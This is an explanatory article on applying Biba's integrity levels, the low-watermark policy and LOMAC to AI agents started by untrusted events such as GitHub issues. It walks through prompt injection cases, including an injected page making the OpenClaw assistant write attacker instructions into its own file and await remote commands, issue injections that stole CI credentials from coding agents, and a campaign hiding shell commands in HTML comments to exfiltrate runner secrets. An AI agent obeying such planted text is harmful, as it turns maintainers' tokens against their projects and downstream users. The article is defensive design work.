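# Integrity levels for AI agent runs started by untrusted events

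## Agent runs that outsiders can start

An integrity level is a rank that a computer system attaches to a program or a piece of data to show how far the system's owner trusts it to be free of corruption. Designers of operating systems have worked with such ranks since the 1970s, on the principle that data anyone could have tampered with should not steer a program that can do damage. In 2025 and 2026 developers began to apply this principle to AI agents. It fits especially well for agents that start work automatically when someone outside the organisation opens a bug report, sends an email or leaves a comment.

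An agent here is a program built around a large language model. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model a set of tools (read a file, send a message, run a command) and scans its output for tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool calls.

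An event-started run is one execution of an agent, launched automatically by an outside event rather than by a user's request. The payload is the text or data that arrives with the event, such as the body of an email.

### From event to effect

Most of the documented cases come from GitHub, a site where a large share of programmers keep and discuss their code. Its automation system, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, which are files in a project's repository that each name a trigger and a series of steps. When the trigger fires, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called the runner, and executes the steps there (Owen, 2026, *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*).

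The maintainers of a public repository, the people with the right to change its code, might set up a triage agent to sort bug reports for them. They give it four tools. The agent uses `read_issue` to fetch a report (GitHub calls it an "issue") and the discussion under it, `read_file` to read the code, `post_comment` to reply to the reporter, and `write_file` to make small corrections, such as fixing a wrong line in the documentation.

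A stranger now opens an issue. The workflow file lists "issue opened" as its trigger, so GitHub starts a runner and gives it a token, a temporary credential that lets the run act on the repository. The runner also receives any secrets the workflow asks for, typically including the model's API key. One of the workflow's steps starts the harness, which assembles a prompt from the maintainers' instructions followed by the payload, the issue's title and body. Some set-ups put only the issue's number in the prompt and have the model fetch the text with `read_issue`, so the stranger's words still reach the model, one step later.

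The model might then call tools to read the source file that the issue mentions, post a comment with a diagnosis and fix a line of documentation. The runner is discarded afterwards, but the comment and the changed file remain. No maintainer approves any step. The stranger chooses when the run starts and supplies the text, and the run acts with the permissions of the maintainers' token.

### Who can fire a trigger, and whose credentials the run holds

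Triggers differ in how easy they are to fire and in how much power they give the runs they start. Some of the easiest to fire start runs with a great deal of power.

| Trigger | Who can fire it | What the run usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| New issue | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | The repository's own token, plus any secrets the workflow asks for |
| Comment | The same people, unless the workflow checks who commented | The same |
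| Pull request (a proposed code change) from an outsider's copy, under the `pull_request` trigger | Anyone with an account | A read-only token and no secrets |
| The same pull request under `pull_request_target` | Anyone with an account | The token and secrets of the project that receives the proposal |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The mailbox, and any other accounts the operator has connected |
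| Support ticket | Any customer, often any visitor to the website | The agent's help-desk account, often with customer records |
| Webhook (a message one web service sends another when something happens) | Anyone who can reach the address, unless the receiver checks a signature | A service account that the operator chose |
| Schedule | Nobody outside, since a clock fires it | The operator's token and secrets |

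A nightly run that reads the day's new issues takes in strangers' text just as a run started by each issue does, only later. A valid signature on a webhook proves which service sent the message, but not who wrote its contents. For example, a help-desk service can sign and forward a ticket that an attacker wrote.

One line of configuration, the choice between two pull-request triggers, determines which credentials a run gets. GitHub gives `pull_request` runs from outside copies of a project weak credentials because an outsider wrote the code. It gives `pull_request_target` runs the receiving project's credentials so that they can do chores such as labelling the proposal, which is safe as long as the run never executes anything the outsider wrote. Maintainers often get this wrong. In early March 2026, Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, carried an advisory about "hackerbot-claw",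 an autonomous attack campaign that scanned public repositories for workflows with privileged triggers and no check on who set them off. Of five successful attacks that InfoQ (2026) describes, three used `pull_request_target` together with the attacker's own code, and the other two inserted commands into a shell script.

Researchers at Novee Security, a company that tests systems by attacking them, scanned roughly 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 with workflows that ran with elevated trust on input an attacker controlled. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* summarises the finding. The affected share is only about 1%, but these are widely used projects, and each may supply code to many others. InfoQ relays a partial remedy for workflows that comments start, which is to check the commenter's association with the project and run only for members. That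 works for a command such as "deploy this", but it would make a triage agent useless, because triage is meant to deal with people the project does not know.

Outside GitHub, the operator is often a private person. OpenClaw, for example, is a personal assistant agent that its owner can connect to WhatsApp and Telegram. HiddenLayer, a security company, demonstrated an attack in which text on a web page caused OpenClaw to write the attacker's instructions into one of its own files, `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent then waited silently for commands from the attacker's server, so the attacker could give it new work at any time.

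### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

The attack on OpenClaw was a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text instead of the operator's. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

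A language model receives the operator's instructions, the payload and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and every part of that sequence can affect what it produces next. Developers mark off the parts with special delimiters and train their models to give the operator's part priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions but cannot rule it out, because the delimiters are also input to the same computation.

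Triage agents also have difficulty telling reproduction steps from attacks, and better training would not obviously fix this. A good bug report is full of instructions, such as "install version 3", "open this file" and "look at line 40", and an agent that ignored them would be useless. The difference between a reproduction step and an attack is whether the author is entitled to ask for the action, which often can't be determined from the wording alone.

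Developers measure how often attacks succeed and publish the results in system cards, the test reports released with new models. The best recent success rates are very low. Anthropic's agent tests for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, included prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after fifteen attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

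If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of what attackers might try, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 2.3%. Results also depend on the test. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attempts to the model it faces, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A single attempt in that test succeeded more often than fifteen attempts did against the same model in the Gray Swan test. For Opus 4.6, whose card appeared in February 2026, VentureBeat reports a 0% success rate across 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% for a single attempt on an agent that operates a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt on that interface, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

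Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, and this matters more for event-started runs than for most uses of a model. An attacker can open another issue for free, and each issue starts a fresh run that usually has no record of earlier attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 2025 success rates for that model of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.953¹⁰, about 38%, and at least one of a hundred with probability 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, about 99%. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is well below that, evidently because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. An operator who does not know which kind of target he is running cannot count on that resistance.

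Progress since then has been fast, and not all of it has come from the models. In Anthropic's own browser tests of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. Stronger models have also followed Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card Anthropic published in November, and prompt injection in agentic systems still has its own heading there. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

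Whether 2% is tolerable depends on what the run can do. It is clearly tolerable if the agent can only suggest a label. But if the agent holds a token with write access to code that thousands of companies install, an attacker with a free account has decent odds of succeeding in an afternoon. That risk is the practical reason to use rules that do not depend on the model's judgement.

### Two disclosures and a campaign without a model

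In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that he named Comment and Control, after the "command and control" channels that intruders use to direct compromised machines. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the GitHub Copilot Agent. All three run on GitHub Actions, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could use the authority of the workflow around it. That the same kind of text hijacked products from three companies suggests the problem lies more in the setup they share than in a mistake by any one vendor.

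Elad Meged of Novee Security reached much the same view from a second set of attacks, on the vendors' own repositories, which he presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged stole secrets from the automated build systems of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with each company's agent in its default configuration. For Anthropic, he used an injection in a GitHub issue to run his own code on the runner, which let him read arbitrary files and take credentials for both GitHub and Anthropic's service. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* adds that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process and finally assigned the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-54316. Because the vendors shipped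 similar defaults to their customers, other organisations could have been exposed to the same attacks.

After persuading the model, the attacker in each of these chains also relied on a fault in the software around it. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes these faults. Gemini CLI executed code before its sandbox was in place. Claude Code let data out through an internet domain on its approved list. With Codex, the attacker's instructions persisted from one pass of the workflow into the next. Vendors can fix these faults as they would other software bugs. PointGuard AI, which sells security products, found no confirmation of widespread exploitation at the time of the disclosure.

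A mass attempt to exploit a related weakness followed within the month, and it did not require a model. On September 1, 2026, somebody posted 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to public GitHub repositories in 43 minutes, and six more in the next two minutes. The security company Radware traced the 83 items to 74 accounts, many of them probably stolen, and to 61 repositories, including those of the security scanner Trivy and GitHub's own documentation. Owen explains how the posts worked. Each one hid a shell command in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display on the page. Some workflows paste an issue's text directly into a shell script before running it, so the stranger's text becomes part of the program. The command then gathered the runner's environment variables, which often include tokens and keys, and tried to send them to the attacker's server.

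Radware found evidence in two cases that the command had run, but could not establish whether the attacker had gained write access or altered any code. The campaign may have stolen little, but it showed how easily one person can set off triggers at scale. Radware's Zvika Babo said that "every user with a GitHub account can try to run this attack".

Script injection can be prevented in the same way as SQL injection. InfoQ recommends putting the stranger's text in an environment variable, so that the shell receives it as a value and does not execute it. A project that does this everywhere is safe from the September campaign, but if it runs a triage agent, it is still vulnerable to prompt injection because the agent has to read the text for meaning. Radware also advises giving few permissions and few secrets to runs that outsiders can start, and keeping those runs apart from jobs with elevated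 rights. This advice applies to agents without change.

### Subjects, objects and levels

Security engineers described this kind of problem in terms of subjects and objects long before language models existed. A subject is whatever acts, such as a running program or an agent run. An object is whatever a subject reads or writes, such as a file, a comment or a database row. In the triage example, the run is the subject, and the issue, source files, workflow file and comments are objects.

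Both kinds of thing can carry an integrity level, which records where a thing came from and who could have altered it. Two levels are enough to begin with. The stranger's issue is low, even if it is an honest, accurate and helpful bug report, because anybody could have written anything in it. The project's source code is high because maintainers reviewed every line before it went in. The workflow file and the maintainers' instructions to the agent are also high.

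Integrity is separate from confidentiality, which concerns who may see data, so a system that tracks both needs two labels. A public project's source code has high integrity and no confidentiality. A stranger's private report of a security hole has low integrity and high confidentiality, because the maintainers have no particular reason to trust it but must keep it quiet. A failure of integrity can lead to a loss of confidentiality, as when low-integrity text steered a run that could read secrets and Meged obtained Anthropic's credentials.

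Labels have no effect unless something enforces them. A reference monitor does this. It is a small trusted component that checks every access and that no subject can bypass. For the triage agent, it would sit between the harness and GitHub. When the model produces a call to `write_file`, the monitor looks up the levels of the run and the file, applies a fixed rule, and allows or refuses the call. It never reads the issue, so the issue's text can't change how it applies the rule. A sentence in the prompt that forbids changes to the workflow file doesn't give the same protection, because a successful injection makes the model disregard the prompt.

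The monitor can't allow or block a call unless the run also has an integrity level. The right level is not obvious in this example, because a stranger's action started the run, which suggests a low level, but the maintainers wrote its instructions and gave it their token, which suggests a high one. Under Kenneth Biba's rules from the 1970s, a high-integrity run may not call `read_issue` on the stranger's report, and a low-integrity run may not call `write_file` on the project's code.

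## Biba's integrity rules and the level at which a run starts

Kenneth Biba set out these rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted a version of the Multics operating system that could safely hold classified files. In an earlier secrecy model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, a program may not read data above its clearance or write to anything below it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. Biba was concerned with sabotage. His example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many unimportant programs consult and a few logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. One secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave every program and file a separate rank for integrity.

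For Biba, a program has integrity if its owner can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program behaves properly, and Biba's rules then keep other programs from corrupting it. The rules do little about accidental errors. Biba compares these to the monkey that types *Hamlet* if it lives long enough, since an error in a privileged program will eventually make an improper change. An agent run's integrity level will not prevent it from putting a wrong correction into the documentation, even if the run reads only trusted files.

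Biba designed his rules to counter malice, both direct and indirect. In a direct attack, one program overwrites another's data. In an indirect attack, it supplies data or code that the other program then uses. Biba compares the first to a stabbing and the second to poisoning somebody's food. Prompt injection is an indirect attack, because the stranger doesn't change the source code himself but writes an issue that leads the agent to change it.

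### Reading, writing and invoking

Biba distinguishes three kinds of access. A subject observes an object when the object's contents can affect the subject's later state. It modifies an object when it changes what a later observer will find there. It invokes another subject when it requests a service from that subject, as when one process wakes another. Biba treats invocation as a special case of modification because the call changes the state of the invoked subject.

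Biba counts running a program file as observation, not invocation, because the subject is fetching instructions from the file. Teaching materials tend to blur this distinction. Two sets of lecture slides, UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) and Purdue University's *Integrity*, present the invocation rule as a rule about which subjects may "execute" which others. The distinction matters because a subject may observe things at higher levels but may invoke only subjects at its own level or below. A low-level run may therefore execute a script from the project's own code, which is more trustworthy than the run itself, and the script then acts at the run's low level. The same run may not send requests to a high-level deployment service. A high-level run may send requests to low-level services but may not execute a stranger's code, which is the mistake behind the `pull_request_target`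 attacks.

Four levels are enough for the triage example. Text from a stranger has level 0, text from a known contributor has level 1, and text from a maintainer has level 2. Each person has the same level as their text. The workflow file and the main branch (the official version of the code) have level 3, because maintainers review every change before it gets there.

Governments have established procedures for deciding that a document is secret, but Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues (1991) objected in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* that nobody had comparable criteria for assigning integrity levels. They also thought that ranked levels suited few practical problems. The lack of criteria matters less for a code repository, where the platform already records each person's standing in the project. Standing is still a crude substitute for quality, since a stranger who has spent a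 week on a bug may understand it better than any maintainer.

An object's level can also mean either the quality of its information or the object's importance, a distinction made in the Purdue University slides. Biba assigned levels by importance, according to the damage that sabotage could do to national security. An incoming issue should be rated by quality, for which the author's standing is the best available guide, and the main branch by importance, because other people install the code. An object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. An agent that copies a stranger's malicious "fix" into the main branch lowers the branch's quality below its importance.

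Each of Biba's levels consists of a rank and a set of compartments, which name areas of work such as logistics or budget control. One level is at least as high as another only if its rank is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's, so there may be two levels where neither is as high as the other. For example, a project could give its documentation editor the level (2, {docs}) and its release manager (2, {releases}), and then neither could change the other's files. The minimum of two levels is the lower rank together with the compartments they share, so the minimum of (2, {docs, releases}) and (1, {docs}) is (1, {docs}). The triage example needs only the ranks.

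### Strict integrity

Under the strict integrity policy, levels stay fixed. With i(x) for the level of x, a subject s may

- read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o) (no-read-down),
- write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s) (no-write-up),
- invoke another subject s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s) (the invocation rule).

The policy guarantees that information never moves from a lower object to a higher one, however many programs handle it on the way. Biba proves this by following the chain of reads and writes. Suppose that run s₁ reads an issue o₁ and writes a comment o₂, and that a later run s₂ reads the comment and writes a file o₃. Each write requires that the object be no higher than the run, and each read requires that the run be no higher than the object. Together they give

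i(o₃) ≤ i(s₂) ≤ i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁).

If a stranger wrote the issue, then i(o₁) = 0 and every other term must also be 0, so o₃ cannot be a file on the main branch. A longer chain only adds terms of the same kind. The proof holds whatever the runs do with the text, so it applies to a language model as well as to a sorting routine. It requires that the operator assigned the levels correctly and that every access goes through the reference monitor.

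Strict integrity requires only a little trust in the subject. The Purdue slides point out that a program can write nonsense without having read anything, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. A level-3 subject must therefore be trusted to produce level-3 output when all its input is at level 3 or above. It does not have to be trusted to handle lower-level input, because it never receives any.

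At level 3, the triage run could correct the documentation but may not read the report describing the problem, because 3 ≤ 0 is false. At level 0, it may read the report and post a comment in the issue's thread, which is also at level 0, but it may not change the main branch. The maintainers wanted one run to do both jobs, which strict integrity does not allow.

The maintainers also cannot split the work between two runs at different levels that talk to each other. In Biba's model, a call that returns an answer consists of two invocations, one in each direction, so each subject needs the right to invoke the other. The invocation rule allows this only if their levels are equal. A level-3 run could hand a stranger's issue number to a level-0 helper but could not receive the helper's summary.

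Biba nevertheless recommended strict integrity for Multics. He thought it gave the greatest practicable protection, and that a simple rule applied everywhere was the easiest to enforce and certify. He conceded that it would be too cumbersome for some environments. According to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, it is the only one of Biba's policies that had much continuing influence, and "the Biba model" usually means this policy.

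### The low-watermark policy

Biba's low-watermark policy has the same write and invocation rules. Only the read rule differs: a subject may read anything, but after s has read o, its new level is

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).

A run that starts at level 3 and reads a known contributor's issue falls to level 1 and cannot rise again. If it also reads a stranger's comment on the issue, it falls to level 0.

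Biba proves that this policy gives the same guarantee as strict integrity, provided that each access finishes before the next begins and that reading comes before writing. An agent's harness has to follow that order. If it passed the issue's text to the model before the monitor lowered the run's level, the model could produce a `write_file` call that the monitor would check against the old, higher level.

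The policy trusts a subject slightly more broadly than strict integrity does. The subject must produce output at least as good as the worst thing it has read, whatever level that is. If a run has read nothing below level 1, its output counts as level 1.

The low-watermark policy has the advantage of letting the triage agent's run read its own trigger, but the run then drops to level 0 and may not write to the main branch. Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a subject can lose the right to change objects it needs partway through its work (self-revocation) and can only recover by starting again. In *Biba's Other Policies*, Young describes a related problem called "label creep", in which subjects' levels fall further than the actual danger warrants.

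Biba also sketched a version that lowers the level of objects. If a level-0 run writes to a level-3 file, the write succeeds and the file becomes level 0. He thought this version ill-suited to real systems because careless programs would lower everything to the bottom level, and because it reveals a bad change only afterwards. A still weaker variant blocks nothing and keeps a "corruption level" for each subject and object as an audit record. The maintainers of a small project might find that record useful, but it wouldn't keep a bad change out of their code.

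### The ring policy and its disputed rule

Under the ring policy, levels are fixed and any subject may read any object. The write rule is again i(o) ≤ i(s).

Secondary sources disagree about the invocation rule in Biba's ring policy. *U4. Biba*, a set of GoConqr study notes, reverses the usual rule, so that a "dirty" subject may invoke a "clean" tool to touch a clean object. In Biba's own axiom, a subject s₁ may invoke s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁), as in his other two policies, and Mayfield and colleagues transcribe it the same way. The mix-up may come from the Multics hardware rings, which Biba named the policy after and describes later in the same report. In Multics, a program can call into a more privileged ring, though only from a permitted range of rings. Biba lists this freer invocation among the differences between the hardware and his policy.

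All three policies therefore share their write and invocation rules, and differ only in what happens when a subject tries to read something below its own level. Strict integrity refuses the read, the low-watermark policy allows it but lowers the subject's level, and the ring policy allows it and leaves the subject's level unchanged.

The ring policy is the most convenient of the three and has the weakest guarantee. It stops a low-level subject from changing a high-level object directly, but it doesn't stop a high-level subject from reading bad data and acting on it. Biba relies on the program to validate whatever it observes, and he says that some form of program verification must show that it does. Young describes this as an assumption that the subject can properly filter what it receives.

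Prompt injection breaks this assumption. A programmer can write a parser that rejects every malformed date and prove that it does. Nobody can give a comparable proof for a language model that reads free text, and the attack success rates in system cards measure how often the model's filtering fails. In each successful attack, a subject under the ring policy would have let a stranger's instructions affect whatever it was allowed to change.

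The outcomes for the triage agent's four tools are as follows.

| Policy and starting level | `read_issue` on a stranger's issue (0) | `read_file` on the main branch (3) | `post_comment` in the issue's thread (0) | `write_file` on the main branch (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity, level 3 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Low-watermark, level 3 | Allowed, and the run falls to 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only until the run reads the issue |
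| Ring, level 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any of the three, level 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The three policies give the same result for a run that starts at level 0, because there is nothing below that level to read. The choice between them matters only when a run starts at a higher level than some of the text it tries to read.

### Starting a run is an invocation

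The invocation rule already restricts the starting level, which the table takes as given. Biba counts creating, deleting and waking a process as invocations when he applies strict integrity to Multics, so a process p may create or wake p′ only if i(p′) ≤ i(p). If a stranger at level 0 opens an issue and that wakes a level-3 run, the launch breaks the rule before the run reads anything. This is true even if the event carries no text, because the stranger has already influenced a trusted program by choosing when it acts.

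GitHub's dispatcher, the program that matches events to workflows, starts a run because it has read the stranger's event, which Biba's model treats as observing a level-0 object. This restricts the dispatcher even if GitHub is trustworthy and the dispatcher is at level 3. Under strict integrity, it may not read the event. Under the low-watermark policy, it may read the event, but it then falls to level 0 and can start only level-0 runs. Only the ring policy lets it read the event and then start a run above level 0, on the assumption that it handles untrusted events correctly. That assumption is fairly safe for the dispatcher, which compares the event's type with a list, but poor for the model, which is the next program to receive the stranger's text.

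Multics needed a similar exception, because ordinary programs have to be able to request services from the operating system's protected core. Biba let them in only at fixed entry points, called gates. The core had to check that the caller was entitled to the data it pointed to, and that the function's specification allowed each value. He also recommended copying the values on entry, so that the caller could not alter them after the check. An issue number can pass through a gate, since the receiving program can check that it is a whole number and that the issue exists, but the issue's text can't, because no specification defines which English sentences are acceptable.

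### A launch level from three minimums

Biba's rules yield a ceiling on the level at which an event-started run may begin. The run reads its instructions, so under no-read-down it may not be higher than they are. Whoever fired the event invoked the run, so it may not be higher than that person or service. It also reads the payload. Biba dealt with a close parallel in Multics, where processes left messages for one another in a shared queue: a process could write a message only at or below its own level, and could take one out only if its own level was no higher than the message's. The payload is such a message, and the run may not be higher than the payload's author. The highest level that satisfies all three conditions is

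launch level = min(instructions, whoever fired the event, author of the payload).

This formula applies Biba's rules to event-started runs and does not appear in the MITRE report. If a payload has several authors, as an issue with comments does, the formula uses the lowest integrity level among them. The result is only an upper limit on the run's starting level, since Biba wanted each subject to have the lowest level at which it could still do its job.

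An operator who checks only one of the three can go badly wrong.

| Event | Instructions | Fired by | Payload's author | Launch level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A maintainer's comment starts triage of a stranger's issue | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger resends a maintainer's old, digitally signed email to the agent | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A maintainer opens an issue, and the workflow loads its prompt from a wiki page that anyone can edit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
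| A known contributor opens an issue | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A maintainer opens an issue | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A clock starts a run over issues that only maintainers wrote | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the operator checks only the instructions, the stranger's new issue gets level 3, because the maintainers wrote and reviewed the workflow file. The operator would then trust the stranger's words as much as the main branch. Checking only who fired the event prevents this, but it still gives level 2 when a maintainer asks for triage of a stranger's report. The maintainer, though honest, may not have read the report closely, or may have missed an instruction that GitHub does not display on the page.

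Checking only the payload's author fails on the resent email. Suppose a maintainer once wrote to the agent, "Delete last month's backups", and the message ended up in a public archive. When the stranger resends it a year later, the signature is genuine and the text is unaltered, so the payload earns level 2. But the stranger chose to have the instruction carried out again, at a time when last month's backups may be the only ones left. The wiki page example shows why the instructions need checking even when a maintainer both fired the event and wrote the payload.

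The integrity level of an agent's instructions also depends on who can change what the name used to find them points to. Biba noticed this in the Multics file system, where someone who could rename a directory could make a trusted path lead to a different file. He therefore required every directory to have an integrity level at least as high as that of its contents. Similarly, if a workflow loads the agent's prompt from a named branch, the prompt is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can point that name at other code.

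If a maintainer starts a run with only an issue's number as the payload, all three conditions allow the run to start at level 2, even when a stranger wrote the issue. Protection from the stranger's text then depends on the read rule. Strict integrity refuses the call to `read_issue`, while the low-watermark policy allows it and lowers the run to level 0. Under the ring policy, the run reads the text and stays at level 2.

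The ring policy doesn't restrict reading, so the formula loses its terms for the instructions and the payload, and only the invocation rule remains. A stranger's issue can still start only a level-0 run, which is reasonable. Under the reversed rule from the study notes, the stranger could start a level-3 run and have it write to the main branch.

The formula depends on the platform identifying people correctly. A thief with a contributor's account gets level 1 for both the event and the payload, and the September 2026 campaign probably used many stolen accounts. The formula also starts most runs on a public repository at 0, where they cannot change the code, because most events there come from strangers or concern something a stranger wrote. A maintainer who wants a stranger's good bug report to lead to a fix needs an authorised way to raise the report's level. Biba's three policies don't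 provide one, but David Clark and David Wilson's later integrity model does.

### Whether the weights and the system prompt belong to the subject

A run consists of the harness, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, and the text accumulated so far. Biba's framework can classify each of these. It separates subjects from objects and counts program code as an object, because a process executes a file by observing it. By the same reasoning, the weights and the system prompt are objects that the run reads when it starts, and each limits the run's integrity level.

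Irvine and Levin argue for a similar limit on whole systems in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems*. They concluded that a system that puts ordinary commercial software in front of a highly secure data store can be trusted only with modifiable data whose integrity is no higher than that of its interface components. An agent with write access to a repository has much the same design, with a language model as the interface.

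The system prompt is easy to rank because its authors are known and the launch formula already includes it among the instructions. The weights are harder to rank because developers train models largely on text from the public web, much of which strangers wrote. If the low-watermark rule applied to training, the weights would have level 0 and so would every run, including one that a maintainer started and that read only reviewed code. This position is consistent, but it makes the levels useless for telling a dangerous run from a safe one.

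The alternative is to start as Biba does, with somebody outside the system establishing that a program behaves properly and assigning its level accordingly. For a model, that means testing instead of proof, and how much the tests must show depends on the policy. Strict integrity and the low-watermark policy require the model to do acceptable work only when its input is trustworthy, while the ring policy requires this for any input. A vendor's tests can show reasonably well that a model does acceptable work on trustworthy input, though a model tampered with during training could still misbehave on such input.

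An operator who takes this view adds a fourth term to the formula, the level of the weights and harness. Setting it to 3 means trusting the vendor as much as the project's own reviewed code, and it leaves every result in the table unchanged. A more cautious operator sets it to 2. Then no agent can write to the main branch, whoever starts it and whatever it reads, and a maintainer must review its corrections first, as they would a colleague's.

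## Operating systems that lower a program's level as it reads

Under Biba's low-watermark policy, nobody has to choose a program's level in advance, because the level depends on what the program reads. Timothy Fraser, a researcher at NAI Labs, thought this could make integrity rules bearable for ordinary Linux users. In *LOMAC v0.1*, Fraser (1999) announced a partly working prototype. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) described a version that administrators could load into a standard Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) without altering the kernel or any application.

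Type enforcement confines programs more tightly than the low-watermark policy does, because it restricts each program to the privileges it needs. He conceded this in *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)* (2000), a message to the developers of a security project for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. But he wanted "compatibility first and quality of protection second". With the low-watermark policy, one configuration could suit most machines, and users would never have to pick a role or a level from a list.

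### LOMAC's two levels

LOMAC divides a machine into a high part and a low part. The high part holds the process that starts all the others, the system's own programs and the configuration files in the directory `/etc`. Users' files, downloads and programs that use the network are low. Files never change level. A low process may not write to, truncate or delete a high file, and it may not send signals to a high process. A high process may read a low file, but LOMAC then demotes the process to low until it exits.

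LOMAC sets a file's level from its path, using a list of 25 rules. If several rules match, the one with the longest matching path applies. One rule makes all files high by default. Another makes users' files in `/home` low, and a third makes the machine's web pages in `/home/httpd` high. Nobody has to label files one by one, but the rules ignore who wrote a file. This caused trouble in `/tmp`, where all programs leave temporary files. LOMAC treated everything there as low, so programs that depend on temporary files, such as the compiler gcc, could not run at the high level.

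Every network interface counts as a low file, so a web server drops to low when it receives its first message. The administrator doesn't have to list the programs that use the network. The level of a login shell, the program that takes typed commands, also depends on what it reads. The system starts a user's shell at the high level, and the shell drops as soon as it reads the user's settings file, which is low. The settings file for root, the administrator's account, is high, so root's shell stays high until it reads something low.

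Ordinary Linux lets a process running as root do almost anything. LOMAC adds its own check, which ignores user identity. NAI Labs' *LOMAC*, the project's web page, says that a low process running as root is as powerless as any other low process. An intruder who takes over a web server can't replace the system's programs, even with root's privileges. The intruder can still damage users' documents and kill other servers, because LOMAC protects nothing inside the low part of the system.

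LOMAC enforces its rules by intercepting system calls, the requests that processes make to the kernel. Early versions checked the file name in a request, and the kernel then read the name from the program's memory again. A program could swap in a forbidden name between the two steps. Fraser fixed this by copying the name once and giving the kernel the copy, the same precaution Biba had recommended for Multics.

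### How a process loses its own output file

Self-revocation can do real damage in a working system. For example, an administrator might run a script at the high level to rebuild `/etc/hosts`, the file where a machine keeps the names and addresses of other machines.

1. The script opens `/etc/hosts` for writing, which erases the old contents. The script and the file are both high, so LOMAC allows this.
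2. The script writes the first forty entries.
3. It reads more entries from `/home/ana/extra-hosts`, a list that a colleague keeps. The list is low, so LOMAC allows the read and demotes the script.
4. The script tries to write entry forty-one. LOMAC compares the levels again at every write, finds a low process and a high file, and refuses.

The machine now has a hosts file that stops at entry forty. The script can't finish the file, delete it, or restore the old version, because each of those would change a high-integrity file.

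Programs cope badly with this kind of refusal. *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) explains that most programs can handle a refusal when they try to open a file, but few expect one while reading or writing a file they have already opened, so they may crash or malfunction. Even a program that catches the error can leave its output corrupt or inconsistent.

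The refusal may also be unnecessary. *Compatible and Usable Mandatory Access Control for Good-enough OS Security* (2016) treats self-revocation as a mistake by the access control system whenever the lower file contains nothing harmful. Ana's list is probably harmless, but LOMAC cannot tell whether a process that has read low data still works properly or has been taken over by an attacker. If the list did contain an attack, LOMAC would be right to block the write to `/etc/hosts`.

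### Pipes and shared memory

Unix users often connect programs with a pipe, a channel that feeds one program's output to another. For example, the command `ps auxw | less` lists the running processes one screenful at a time. In Fraser's early prototypes, it displayed nothing useful when he ran it at the high level. Both programs and the pipe between them started at the high level. To compile the list, `ps` read some low-level files and dropped to the low level. It could no longer write to the high-level pipe, so `less` had nothing to display.

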